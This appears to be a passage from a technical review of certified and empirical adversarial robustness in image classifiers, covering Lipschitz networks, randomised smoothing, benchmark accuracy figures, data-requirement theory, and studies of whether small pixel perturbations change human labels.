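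- **A formula.** The network learns an unrestricted matrix A and uses W = exp(A − Aᵀ), which is always orthogonal. For a 2 by 2 matrix whose off-diagonal entries differ by t, the result is a rotation by the angle t.
- **A constrained training step.** The optimiser starts from an orthogonal matrix and multiplies it by a small rotation at each step, so it never leaves the set of orthogonal matrices.

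In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) used constrained steps to train networks with up to two billion parameters. They also had to replace convolution, the usual way of combining neighbouring pixels. They proved that if a filter slides over a single channel, wraps around at the edges and preserves all distances, it can only shift the picture and possibly reverse its sign. Their network therefore mixes its channels with an orthogonal matrix, shifts a quarter of them by one position in various directions, and mixes again. Without the shifts, accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 85.0% to 62.2%.

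The training loss also has to penalize small leads, because a tiny lead guarantees the label only within a radius too small to be useful. One version penalizes the network by how far the lead falls short of √2 · L · ε, where ε is the radius the designer wants to guarantee.

### A vote over noisy copies

Randomised smoothing guarantees a radius for almost any classifier, including one whose Lipschitz constant nobody can compute. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved the radius in use today. Starting from a base classifier f, the method works as follows:

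1. Choose a noise strength σ and make many copies of the image x, each with fresh Gaussian noise.
2. Classify every copy with f.
3. Return the class with the most votes. This vote is a new classifier, g.
4. From the votes, calculate a value p that the winner's true share exceeds with high confidence, such as 99.9%.
5. If p is above one half, guarantee the answer of g within the ℓ2 radius σΦ⁻¹(p). Otherwise, give no answer.

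Suppose a classifier labels 9,000 of 10,000 copies of a CIFAR-10 image "cat" after noise with σ = 0.25 is added. Allowing for sampling error, p is about 0.89. Since Φ⁻¹(0.89) is 1.23, the guaranteed radius is 0.25 × 1.23 = 0.31. The noisy copies are about 13.9 from the image, or 45 times as far.

The guarantee applies to g, not f, so it is consistent with the fact that random noise hardly ever produces the short perturbations that fool an ordinary network. Moving the image by r moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by r. The cloud's distribution stays the same perpendicular to r and shifts by ‖r‖/σ standard deviations along r. If r is short compared with σ, the old and new clouds overlap heavily, so most of the votes cannot change, however many pixels the image has.

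An attacker gains most if the "cat" votes fill exactly one side of a flat surface perpendicular to r. Even then, the share of votes for "cat" after the move is at least

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖r‖/σ)

In the example, the share is at least 80% after a move of 0.1, 67% after 0.2 and 51% after 0.3. This lower bound falls to one half at a distance of σΦ⁻¹(p), which is the guaranteed radius.

Ford and colleagues used the same expression to estimate the distance to an ordinary network's nearest error, but a thin pocket of errors beside the image can make that estimate wrong. Such a pocket is too thin to change the vote, so g is still correct at a distance of 0.01 even if the base classifier is wrong there.

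Brau and colleagues connect this to Lipschitz networks. Applying Φ⁻¹ to each class's vote share gives a function with a Lipschitz constant of at most 1/σ, whatever the base classifier is. The averaging limits how steep the function can be, as an orthogonal network does by design.

Voting alone, however, doesn't move the boundary farther from the image. If an ordinary network has a flat boundary 0.1 from the image, the right class gets 66% of the votes at σ = 0.25, and the guaranteed radius is also 0.1. A larger radius requires a base classifier that recognises very noisy images. One can train the base classifier on noisy images, or remove the noise first with a separate network. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2025) takes the second approach, using diffusion models, which learn to remove noise and are used in many image generators.

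The vote takes a lot of computation because the guaranteed radius grows slowly with the number of copies. If every copy votes for the same class and σ is 0.25, the guaranteed radius at 99.9% confidence is 0.62 with 1,000 copies, 0.95 with 100,000 and 1.09 with a million. Hu and colleagues note that the computation required has limited most tests to 1,000 images or fewer. They also consider even a 0.1% chance of a false guarantee too high for security-critical uses.

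### Robust and certified accuracy in 2026

*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) analysed 186 models from RobustBench, a public ranking of robust image classifiers. RobustBench measures robust accuracy with AutoAttack, a set of four searches that *A Light Recipe to Train Robust Vision Transformers* (2022) describes as the de facto standard. The table lists the most robust model in each of three RobustBench categories, along with the best certified results of Hu and colleagues. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that a model classifies correctly and for which its prediction is guaranteed not to change within the stated radius.

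| Data and limit on the perturbation | How measured | Accuracy without perturbation | Accuracy within the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | Search | 93.6% | 75.3% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | Search | 95.5% | 87.3% |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | Search | 78.8% | 62.1% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.14 | Guarantee | 92.7% | 81.7% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.42 | Guarantee | 92.7% | 55.8% |
| ImageNet, ℓ2 0.14 | Guarantee | 57.0% | 41.2% |
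| ImageNet, ℓ2 1.0 | Guarantee | 41.0% | 22.4% |

Training can make a classifier much smoother. An ordinary CIFAR-10 network scores 0% at ℓ∞ 8/255, and the best adversarially trained one scores 75%. The average over all 98 models in that category, which date from 2018 to 2024, is 53%. The best scores have improved slowly since then. Stalder and colleagues' best network reached 74.3% in June 2026, and Brau and colleagues reported a state of the art of about 74% in October.

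The guarantees cover much smaller perturbations. A perturbation with an ℓ2 length of 0.14, spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 image, changes each value by about two thirds of a grey level. A perturbation of up to 8/255 per value can have an ℓ2 length of 1.74, about twelve times as much. *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) notes that the best ℓ∞ guarantees come from converting ℓ2 ones. The conversion divides the ℓ2 radius by √d, where d is the number of values in the image, so an ℓ2 guarantee has to reach 1.74 to cover 8/255 on CIFAR-10.

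Searched and guaranteed accuracy differ partly because they are measured differently. A search can miss errors, so it gives an upper bound on the true robust accuracy, while a certificate gives a lower bound. The CIFAR-10 figures, 87.3% by search at a perturbation length of 0.5 and 55.8% guaranteed at a length of 0.42, come from different models, so they don't bracket the true value for either one.

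On ImageNet, smoothing has reached much higher certified accuracy than Lipschitz networks have. Cohen and colleagues reported 49% at a radius of 0.5 in 2019. In 2022, Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues reached 71% at that radius in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* by putting an existing diffusion model in front of an existing classifier. The largest LipNeXt network has a lower certified accuracy even at a radius of 0.14, but it classifies each image once instead of thousands of times, and its guarantee isn't probabilistic. On MNIST, *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) reports 92.0% at a radius of 1.25, compared with 89.8% for the best earlier method it tests against.

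### The loss of ordinary accuracy

Papers on robust training usually compare a new model with earlier robust models, so readers don't see how much accuracy a model loses by being made robust. Bunzel instead compared each RobustBench model with ordinary ones. The table gives average differences in accuracy on unaltered images, in percentage points. The middle column includes only models with a published score for an ordinary network of exactly the same design.

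| Category | All models, against the best ordinary model | Against an ordinary model of the same design | Ten most robust models, against the best ordinary model |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | −12.0 | −7.9 | −5.9 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | −7.7 | −4.0 | −5.7 |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ 8/255 | −29.5 | −14.0 | −21.2 |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | −17.9 | −8.5 | −13.1 |

The best robust CIFAR-10 model misclassifies 6.4% of unaltered images, about thirteen times the best ordinary model's 0.5%.

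Comparisons with the best ordinary model exaggerate the accuracy lost to robust training. The best ordinary model on ImageNet, CoCa, scores 91.0% but was trained on billions of additional images. VanillaBench also lists 91.0% as the best score without extra data, so its filter evidently failed to exclude CoCa. The middle column is fairer, but it may understate the loss. Its baselines mostly come from original papers with older training methods, and about a quarter of the robust CIFAR-10 models in the ℓ∞ category used extra training data that would probably have helped an ordinary network too. The true loss on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet may therefore lie between the first two columns.

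Guaranteeing a larger radius further lowers accuracy on unaltered images. Hu and colleagues trained two ImageNet networks of the same size, one for a radius of 0.14 and the other for a radius of 1. Accuracy on unaltered images was 57.0% for the first and 41.0% for the second.

### Do robust classifiers need more data?

People easily recognise slightly altered pictures, so an accurate and robust classifier seems possible for most images. Prach and Lampert (2024), in *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*, argue that learning one may still take an unrealistic amount of data. They prove this for an artificial problem. The first d − 1 coordinates of each input are +1 or −1 at random, and a hidden rule assigns a label to every combination. The last coordinate is tiny, but its sign always equals the label.

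An ordinary learner can read the last coordinate and make no errors, but an attacker can erase that coordinate with a tiny perturbation, so a robust learner has to know the hidden rule. With 1,000 training examples, the construction uses 17 coordinates, and the first 16 have 65,536 possible combinations. The examples cover at most about 1.5% of these, and any learner can only guess on the rest. Its robust accuracy is therefore below 51% on average over all possible rules, although a perfectly robust classifier exists for each one.

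The hidden rule is arbitrary, so knowing one combination doesn't help predict its neighbours. Real images are surely more regular. The theorem shows that robust learning can require exponentially more data than ordinary learning, but experiments are needed to determine whether photographs resemble the example.

Prach and Lampert sorted the directions in CIFAR-10 by how much the images vary along them, to look for faint but useful ones. After they removed the 512 directions with the most variation, only about 2% of the variance was left, but an ordinary network still reached about 85% accuracy. The last 1,024 directions allowed 39% accuracy, although they contain only 0.02% of the variance and the differences along them are too small for any robust classifier to use.

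The 16 directions with the most variation behave like the large coordinates in the artificial problem. A 1-Lipschitz network could use them to fit the training set robustly, reaching 97% certified accuracy when trained without random crops and similar changes. But even an ordinary network given only these directions reached only about 43% accuracy on test images. With these 16 directions and the faint ones beyond the first 512, ordinary test accuracy was 86% and robust test accuracy was 35%.

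This is a more concrete example of the faint patterns that Ilyas and colleagues described, because the useful information here lies in linear directions that anyone can compute from the dataset.

Doubling the number of CIFAR-10 training images raised certified accuracy at a radius of 0.14 by about five percentage points, while more computation on the same images helped much less. Prach and Lampert also ruled out two other explanations. A 1-Lipschitz network could fit the whole training set with almost perfect certified accuracy at a radius of 1, so it had enough capacity for the data available. A single network design reached either 93.2% ordinary accuracy or 61.7% certified accuracy, depending only on the loss.

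The LipNeXt results fit this account. Larger versions were more accurate on unaltered CIFAR-10 images, but their certified accuracy eventually fell, a sign of overfitting. Adding images from a diffusion model to the training set solved this problem, and the largest network then had the best certified accuracy. The benefit of such data may be limited. Brau and colleagues cite a scaling law by Bartoldson and colleagues, which predicts that searched robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 will level off at about 90% even with vastly more computation.

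### A cost that data cannot remove

Zhang, Peng and Yang (2026), in *Nonparametric Classification under Adversarial Attacks*, study problems where some loss remains no matter how much data there is. They assume that the probability that an input x belongs to the first of two classes varies smoothly with x. They first show that a classifier's extra errors under attacks of length r equal, to within a factor of two, its extra errors without an attack plus the probability that an input lies so close to the decision boundary that a perturbation of length r can change the classifier's answer.

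When the class probability is equally smooth in every direction, the smallest extra error that any method can guarantee over all such problems is, in one range of cases and up to constant factors,

n^(−β(1+α)/(2β+d)) + r^(β(1+α)/(β+1))

Here n is the number of training examples, d is the number of dimensions, β measures smoothness, and a larger α means that fewer inputs are nearly ambiguous. Only the first term shrinks as n grows, because the second doesn't contain n. With β = 1, α = ½ and r = 0.01, the second term is about 0.03, ignoring the unknown constant.

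The second term comes from small islands where the more likely class changes. A classifier can ignore an island, which causes errors on the inputs inside it, or draw a boundary around it, which exposes nearby inputs to attack. With β = 1, ignoring an island of width h adds about h² to the error under attack and keeping it adds about r, so ignoring islands narrower than about √r reduces the error. For r = 0.01, that width is 0.1, ten times the length of the attack. The classifier that is most accurate without attacks would keep many of these islands, so in some cases it is not the most accurate under attack.

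If a classifier's smoothness differs between directions, the least smooth direction determines how vulnerable it is to attacks. Greater smoothness in other directions reduces the amount of data needed but doesn't make the classifier less vulnerable.

These results assume that inputs fill the whole space, including places where both classes are equally likely. In Prach and Lampert's example, the classes are instead far apart, and an accurate and robust classifier always exists for separated classes. Whether more data can close the gap for photographs therefore depends partly on how far apart their classes are.

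### Defences that only looked smooth

Researchers have often overestimated how robust a model is because their search for adversarial examples missed ones that existed. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences from one conference and found that seven relied on gradients that were missing, random or misleading. They broke six of the seven completely and one partially by adapting the search to each defence.

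The noise method of Stalder and colleagues shows the same effect on a smaller scale. In training and in use, they add Gaussian noise to every image and then apply a bilateral filter, which smooths an image but keeps its edges. Because the noise changes, a search gets a slightly different gradient each time. A stronger search averages the gradient over many draws of the noise. The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 for adversarially trained networks. The stronger search does not change the accuracy of a network without noise.

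| Network | Without noise and filter | With them, standard search | With them, averaged search |
|---|---|---|---|
| WRN-28-4 | 58.3% | 67.2% | 62.4% |
| WRN-28-10, short training | 61.6% | 69.6% | 67.2% |
| WRN-28-10, long training | 64.4% | 73.1% | 70.9% |
| WRN-82-12 | 71.4% | 74.3% | 73.0% |

For the smallest network, more than half of the apparent gain disappears under the averaged search. The rest remains, so the method seems to add some real robustness. Stalder and colleagues suspect that the filter also hides part of the gradient, so they built another search without the noise. Their method still helped under that search, but it no longer showed especially large gains against stronger perturbations. In the last row, the score without noise comes from another group's network, which was trained on three times as much generated data, so that comparison is less exact.

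*Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (Wang, 2026) replaces a network's usual last layer, which multiplies features by weights, with one that picks the class whose typical features are closest. In an ordinarily trained ResNet-34, this kept accuracy high under small perturbations that made the usual version's accuracy collapse. That comparison used a single gradient-based search, so it is weak evidence by itself. Wang's full method also makes an all-or-nothing choice inside the network, which blocks gradients, and Wang warns that a standard test would give a false sense of security. Wang therefore also searches for perturbations on substitute models, including the network with its usual last layer.

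A guarantee doesn't depend on how thoroughly anyone has searched for adversarial examples, but the program that computes it has to be correct. Many programs estimate each layer's constant with the power method, which repeatedly multiplies a vector by the weight matrix and its transpose and approaches the largest singular value from below. If the estimate is 1% too low in each of 30 layers, the product is 26% too low and the claimed radius is 35% too large. Brau and colleagues describe a study in which Tobler, Syeda and Murray exploited flaws in a published certification program. The program certified a model as robust on 98.42% of MNIST test digits at a radius of 1.58, but a search found more adversarial examples within that radius than this percentage allows.

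## Does a small change in pixels always leave the true class unchanged?

Robust accuracy and certified accuracy both count an answer as correct if it matches the original image's label. Both measures therefore depend on the assumption that no perturbation within the size limit changes the true class. In standard datasets, images of different classes lie much further apart than the usual limits, which seems to support this assumption. But when researchers deliberately altered images to change what they show, people often gave them a different label even though the changes were much smaller than the distances between classes.

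### Gaps between classes in real datasets

*A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues, 2020) calls a collection of images r-separated if images of different classes are always at least 2r apart. Here r is a distance, not the perturbation r. Two images of different classes can then each move any distance less than r without meeting.

For each training and test image, they found the nearest training image with a different label, using the ℓ∞ norm. They used MNIST, CIFAR-10, SVHN (photographed house numbers) and Restricted ImageNet (some ImageNet photographs sorted into nine broad classes). The last column is from a control with randomly assigned labels.

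| Dataset | Usual perturbation limit | Smallest gap, training to training | Smallest gap, test to training | r (half the training gap) | Smallest training gap with random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.737 | 0.812 | 0.37 | 0.231 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.212 | 0.220 | 0.106 | 0.125 |
| SVHN | 0.031 | 0.094 | 0.110 | 0.047 | 0.012 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.180 | 0.224 | 0.090 | 0.000 |

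In every dataset r exceeds the usual limit, by a factor of 1.5 for SVHN and 18 for Restricted ImageNet.

Two of these figures depend on removing a few training examples. The SVHN training set contains one picture twice, labelled once as a 1 and once as a 5, and a noisy image with a wrong label. Yang and colleagues removed three of its 73,257 examples. Restricted ImageNet contains three photographs that appear twice, once labelled as a cat and once as a dog, and two other very noisy training images. With the duplicates left in, the smallest gap between classes would be zero, and no classifier could match both labels of a duplicated image.

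The gaps are less impressive given the control with random labels, in which two of the four datasets would still count as separated. With random labels, the smallest gap between differently labelled images was 0.125 on CIFAR-10, twice the 0.062 needed for separation at the usual limit. On MNIST it was 0.231, above the required 0.2. The average distance from a CIFAR-10 training image to the nearest one with another label was 0.479 with the real labels and 0.476 with random ones.

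This happens because two unrelated photographs nearly always differ a lot in at least one pixel, which is enough to make their ℓ∞ distance large. The measurement mostly shows that dataset images are far apart, and it doesn't establish how people would label the images between them.

### Why separated classes allow a robust classifier

Yang and colleagues proved that if the classes are r-separated, some classifier is right about every image and keeps its answer under every perturbation shorter than r. Score each class i by

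fᵢ(x) = (distance from x to the nearest image of class i) / r

and choose the class with the lowest score. The proof takes three steps:

1. Moving x by a distance t changes its distance to any set of images by at most t, by the triangle inequality. Each score therefore changes by at most t/r, which makes its Lipschitz constant at most 1/r.
2. If x belongs to class y, its score for y is 0. Every other class is at least 2r away, so the other scores are at least 2.
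3. After a move shorter than r, the score for y is below 1 and the other scores are above 1, so the answer is still y.

For CIFAR-10, r is 0.106, which allows each pixel value to change by up to 27 grey levels. An image perturbed by 0.1 is still within 0.1 of its own class and at least 0.112 from every other class.

The theorem describes a classifier built from every image of each class, and nobody has all of those images. Yang and colleagues trained networks on the test images as well as the training images to check that an ordinary network design can at least represent something similar. The networks reached 99.99% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 with perturbations of up to 0.031, and 99.98% on MNIST with perturbations of up to 0.1. They concluded that the accuracy lost in robust training comes from current methods and isn't inherent in the task.

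With only the training images available, the construction becomes close to a nearest-neighbour rule, which works badly on photographs. In *Adversarial Feature Alignment*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2024) measured the rule's accuracy on CIFAR-10 as 35% with ℓ2 distances and 18% with ℓ∞ distances, compared with 97% and 79% on MNIST. Images within a class are too spread out. In all the datasets they measured, some pairs from the same class were 1.0 apart in the ℓ∞ norm, the largest distance possible.

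Park and colleagues proved that the nearest-neighbour rule would make no errors if no two images in a class were further apart than the gap between that class and the nearest other class. This condition fails, which they take to mean that accuracy and robustness inherently conflict in pixel space. I think that goes too far. The failure shows that pixel distance is a poor guide to the class of a new photograph, but a classifier doesn't have to rely on pixel distance.

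### Changing a digit on purpose

Testing the claim that small perturbations preserve labels requires showing people images that are close to a dataset image but not in the dataset. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues did this with handwritten digits in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020). They looked for invariance-based adversarial examples, which are correctly classified images altered so that their true class changes but the classifier's answer doesn't. They allowed only perturbations up to a size ε, and the new class had to be one of the classifier's classes, so unreadable images didn't count.

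The idea comes from Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018), in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, who set no limit on the size of the change. They built a network that turns an image into an equally long list of numbers without losing information, so they could also run it backwards. Only some of those numbers, the class scores, determine the network's answer. They combined the class scores of one image with the remaining numbers of another and ran the network backwards. The result looked like the second image but had exactly the first image's scores for all 1,000 ImageNet classes. A gradient-based search produced similar pictures for an ordinary ResNet-152.

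This result concerns what networks ignore and has no bearing on small changes. Tramèr and colleagues point out that without a limit on the size of the change, an unaltered 3 that the network mistakes for an 8 would count as an invariance-based example for any correctly classified 8.

One automated method starts with an MNIST test digit and takes training digits of other classes. It rotates these by up to 20 degrees, shifts them by up to 6 pixels, and slants and resizes them, which should leave their class unchanged. It then picks the version closest to the original digit and moves every pixel of the original towards it, by at most ε. For some digits the target class is fixed in advance, so a 1, for instance, always moves towards a 7 or a 4.

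A second version limits the number of changed pixels instead of the size of each change. It clusters the pixels that differ strongly, tries every combination of clusters, and uses an image generator to judge which result looks most like a real digit. One of the researchers also altered 50 test digits by hand in a pixel editor that enforced the limit.

Forty people then each labelled 100 digits, half of which were unaltered. A change counted as successful if at least 70% of the people agreed on a new label.

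| Permitted change | Method | Digits that people relabelled |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 per pixel | Automated | 21% |
| 0.3 per pixel | By hand | 26% |
| 0.4 per pixel | Automated | 37% |
| 0.4 per pixel | By hand | 88% |
| About 26 of the 784 pixels, by any amount | Automated | 55% |

On 98 of the 100 unaltered digits, everyone gave the same label, so careless answers can't explain these results.

These changes are easy to see. A change of 0.4, or 102 grey levels, can fade a white stroke to 0.6 and raise the black background to 0.4, which leaves little contrast between them. A change of 0.5 could turn any digit into a uniform grey square. The experiment is therefore evidence against the label-preservation claim at limits of 0.3 and 0.4, which researchers have used for MNIST, but it didn't test the smaller limit of 0.1.

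*The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings* (2015) reports an earlier experiment with the opposite outcome, in which 349 people looked at MNIST digits altered to fool a network. Up to 112 pixels, about 14% of the image, could be altered, yet people still recognised the overwhelming majority of the digits. Tramèr and colleagues needed only about 26 pixels because they chose pixels that would turn one digit into another. The pixels in the earlier experiment were chosen for their effect on a network, so to a person the changes were closer to random damage. People's answers, like a network's, can stay the same after a large change that wasn't designed to alter them, yet change after a smaller one that was.

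### Networks that keep an outdated answer

Tramèr and colleagues then tested whether classifiers' predictions matched people's new labels. The table covers three of their six models. Robust accuracy is measured against the original labels, and agreement is measured only on automatically generated examples that people had relabelled.

| Classifier | Robust accuracy at 0.3 | Agreement with people at 0.3 | Robust accuracy at 0.4 | Agreement with people at 0.4 |
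|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ResNet-18 | 0% | 33% | 0% | 51% |
| Adversarially trained at 0.3 | 92% | 0% | 7% | 16% |
| Binary-ABS | 77% | 0% | 60% | 8% |

The samples are small, about 21 digits at a perturbation size of 0.3 and 37 at 0.4, so the ordinary network's 33% is about seven digits. But all five robust models agreed with people less often than the ordinary network did at both perturbation sizes.

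This can happen with Binary-ABS because it first thresholds every pixel at 0.5, much as the adversarially trained MNIST network mentioned earlier seemed to do. If the original digit is purely black and white, changing its pixels by up to 0.4 has no effect on the model, even if people see a different digit. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2019) gives an example in which a 1 and a 4 become identical after thresholding.

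One network came with a proof that it classifies at least 87% of MNIST test digits correctly under every perturbation of up to 0.4 per pixel. It gave the original label to 96% of the 100 automatically generated examples with perturbations of that size. It agreed with people on 60% of those examples according to the paper's introduction, or 63% according to its results section. On the 50 handmade examples, it agreed with people 12% of the time.

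A classifier that never changed its answer would get almost exactly these figures, because people relabelled 37% of the automated examples and 88% of the handmade ones, leaving 63% and 12% with their original labels. The proof is still correct, since it guarantees only that the network's answer stays the same. The network is wrong about the relabelled digits because their correct labels changed.

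Tramèr and colleagues also trained a series of networks with limits from 0 to 0.4. Networks trained with larger limits agreed with people less often about the relabelled digits. Some of this excess stability extended beyond the training limit. A network trained at 0.2 had only 6% robust accuracy at 0.3, yet it did worse than an ordinary network on the relabelled digits at 0.3 and above.

One classifier can have both faults. The 2019 paper illustrates this with the two spheres of Gilmer and colleagues, where the radius alone determines the true class. Suppose a classifier calculates the radius from only 490 of the 500 dimensions. It makes almost no errors on random points. But moving a typical point about 0.7 in the other 10 dimensions can take it from the inner sphere to the outer one without changing the classifier's output. Moving a point along the outer sphere can also change the output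 although the true class stays the same.

### How both results can be true

Yang and colleagues found an r of 0.37 for MNIST, and their theorem implies that some classifier is both accurate and stable under perturbations up to that size. But perturbations of size 0.3 changed people's answers on at least a fifth of the digits.

The gap of 0.737 is the smallest distance between differently labelled digits in the dataset. The altered digits are closer, but they weren't in the dataset, so they didn't affect the measurement. Adding one successfully altered digit, with its new label, would reduce the smallest gap to at most 0.3 and r to at most 0.15.

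A simpler example shows why the gap can't be used to find where people switch from one label to the other. Suppose a dataset contains plain grey squares with brightness 0.1, labelled "dark", and others with brightness 0.9, labelled "light". The gap is 0.8, so r is 0.4, and the theorem's classifier switches its answer at 0.5. If people call everything above 0.3 light, brightening a dark square by just over 0.2 changes its true class. The dataset doesn't show this, because it has no squares with brightness between 0.1 and 0.9.

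Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their measurements cover particular datasets and don't establish what the underlying distribution is like. They add that images of different classes may lie close together but be too rare to appear in a test set. Their conclusion that high robust accuracy is possible on these test sets still stands, because robust accuracy is calculated by treating the original label as correct for every perturbed image within the limit. A classifier could therefore have 100% robust accuracy and still label some perturbed images differently from how people would.

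Ordinary test accuracy doesn't reveal the problem either. MNIST digits are centred, upright and nearly black and white, so even a much larger collection of such digits might never include the altered ones. Tramèr and colleagues also found that such tidy data contain patterns that are too robust. For example, the number of pixels brighter than 0.5 helps predict whether an MNIST digit is an 8, and this pattern survives changes of 0.4, though it presumably has little to do with what makes a digit an 8.

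In a small formal model, one number, either +½ or −½, decides the true class. A second number, +1 or −1, is almost unrelated to the class in general but nearly always matches it in the cleaned-up dataset. A classifier that uses only the second number is accurate on the dataset and withstands changes of up to 0.99 per value. But any change above ½ can reverse the true class, so the classifier is far too stable and can keep its prediction when the true class has changed.

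Training on rotated and shifted digits should make such accidental patterns less useful. This training increased agreement with people, but networks trained with large limits still did worse than an ordinary network. According to *On the Effect of Adversarial Training Against Invariance-based Adversarial Examples* (2023), no method at that time improved resistance to invariance-based examples while preserving resistance to the usual kind.

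### Why no fixed norm can do the job

A smaller limit on perturbation size makes a change in the true class less likely, but it also excludes many changes that people would ignore. Tramèr and colleagues illustrate this conflict with an ImageNet photograph of a goldfinch. Replacing the bird with a pineapple is a perturbation with an ℓ2 norm of 19. Random noise with the same norm leaves the bird in place, and people hardly notice it.

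In a 224 by 224 colour photograph with values scaled from 0 to 1, a perturbation of length 19 spread evenly changes each value by about 12 grey levels. The same length concentrated in one place can change every value by 0.3 in a patch of about 37 by 37 pixels, which is large enough to hold a small object. A classifier required to keep the same label under every perturbation of length 19 must label the pineapple a goldfinch. If the limit is lower, the requirement no longer rules out errors caused by the grain.

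Tramèr and colleagues proved that finding a better measure of distance, one aligned with people's labels, is as hard as the classification task itself. A distance is aligned if every image is closer to all images of its own class than to any image of another class. With such a distance, one could keep a single example of each class and give a new image the class of the closest example. This would always be correct, because the closest example would always be the one from the image's own class. Conversely, a perfect classifier provides an aligned distance, which is 0 for two images of the same class and 1 otherwise.

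Alignment is a very strong requirement, because it requires a chair seen from the side to be closer to the same chair seen from the front than to any table. The result therefore doesn't rule out a cruder use of norms, with a limit on perturbation size so small that hardly any image changes class. But the largest safe limit differs from image to image, and finding it for each image requires knowing how people would label nearby images.

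Existing alternatives to pixel norms haven't solved this. *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?* (2019) compared several distances with people's judgements of small image changes. It cautions against using pixel norms, structural similarity (a common measure of image quality), or distances computed from a deep network's features. Of the 32 attack papers it surveyed, 27 used pixel norms, half of them because other papers had.

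Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018), in *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples*, likewise argue that closeness in an Lp norm is a poor measure of whether two images look alike. According to Tramèr and colleagues, Sharif and colleagues show that ℓ∞ changes of 25/255 can reliably mislead people about CIFAR-10 images. This is about 0.098, slightly below the r of 0.106 that Yang and colleagues measured for the same dataset.

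### Where the claim is weakest

An image that people can barely classify is close to the point where their answer changes, so a small change in its pixels may be enough to change it. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) measured this in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, using the usual CIFAR-10 perturbation limit of 8/255. They attacked a very robust network and collected the 2,629 altered test images it misclassified. Three people and GPT-4 then labelled these images. An image counted as still valid if at least two of the four gave the original label, or if one person did so with high confidence.

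By this rule, 727 images were no longer valid, about 7% of the test set. In 39% of these, most of the people chose the same wrong class as the network. The others showed no clear object. Yet 8/255 is less than a third of the r measured for CIFAR-10.

Many of these images were hard to recognise even before they were altered. The figures imply that the three people recognised about 64% of the altered images on average and missed more than a tenth of the unaltered versions. The three also belonged to the research team, so the exact share of invalid images is uncertain. Excluding the invalid images raises the network's robust accuracy from 73.7% to 79.5%.

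*SCOOTER* (2025), a framework for having people check altered images, excludes images that fit more than one label. Otherwise an attacker could claim success by moving the classifier from one acceptable answer to another. Excluding these images is sensible for judging attacks, but it also removes the cases where the claim that small changes preserve the label is least secure.

Park and colleagues report that the smallest ℓ∞ gap between classes is 0.067 for the hundred classes of CIFAR-100, compared with 0.211 for the ten classes of CIFAR-10. The CIFAR-100 gap barely exceeds the 0.063 needed for separation at 8/255. They also report a smallest ℓ2 gap of zero for CIFAR-100, which contradicts the ℓ∞ figure because images at distance zero are identical. If the zero is correct, CIFAR-100 contains identical images with different labels. Restricted ImageNet avoids most of the difficulty with fine-grained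 classes by using only nine broad ones, so its wide gap doesn't apply to the full thousand classes.

Tramèr and colleagues note that a perturbation with a small ℓ2 length can completely cover a small object. The digits that changed class after edits to about 26 pixels are a measured example. Medical scans could be a more extreme case. In a greyscale scan of 512 by 512 pixels, the diagnosis might depend on a spot of 5 by 5 pixels that is 0.2 brighter than its surroundings, on a scale from 0 to 1. Erasing the spot is a perturbation with an ℓ2 length of 1.0, while changing every pixel by a single grey level has a length of 2.0, so an ℓ2 limit that permits the second change also permits erasing the spot.

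An ℓ∞ limit of 8/255 would prevent a perturbation from erasing that spot, which takes a change of 51 grey levels, but would still allow it to erase a faint shadow 0.03 brighter than the surrounding tissue. None of these studies included doctors reading altered scans, so how often such changes would alter a diagnosis has not been measured.

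## Do small perturbations change what people see?

Tramèr and colleagues altered MNIST digits so that people would read a different digit, but most adversarial perturbations are chosen to fool a network, and researchers usually assume that people will ignore them. Since 2018, several groups have tested that assumption by showing such images to volunteers. The results depend heavily on the task. A perturbation can change which of two options someone picks without changing what they would call the picture, and only a change in what they would call it counts against the claim that small perturbations preserve labels.

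### A glimpse and a forced choice

Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, reasoned that perturbations that fool many networks might also fool people. They computed each perturbation against ten networks at once, after giving some of them an extra layer that blurs a picture roughly as the eye does. The perturbations changed pixel values by up to 32 grey levels, which is easy to see. Each of 38 people saw a picture for 63 or 71 milliseconds, followed by a rapid series of random patterns that interrupted further viewing. They then chose between two classes, such as cat and dog.

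People might make more mistakes simply because a perturbation makes the picture harder to see. To control for this, Elsayed and colleagues also added each perturbation upside down. The flipped perturbation had the same size and nearly the same statistics but no longer lined up with the picture, and it changed two test networks' answers on fewer than 1.5% of the images.

People made more mistakes when the perturbation was the right way up than when it was upside down. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) reports the same experiment with 256 by 256 pixel images and a difference of 4 to 9 percentage points. Of the 35 people who sorted cats from dogs, only 22 were less accurate with the upright version.

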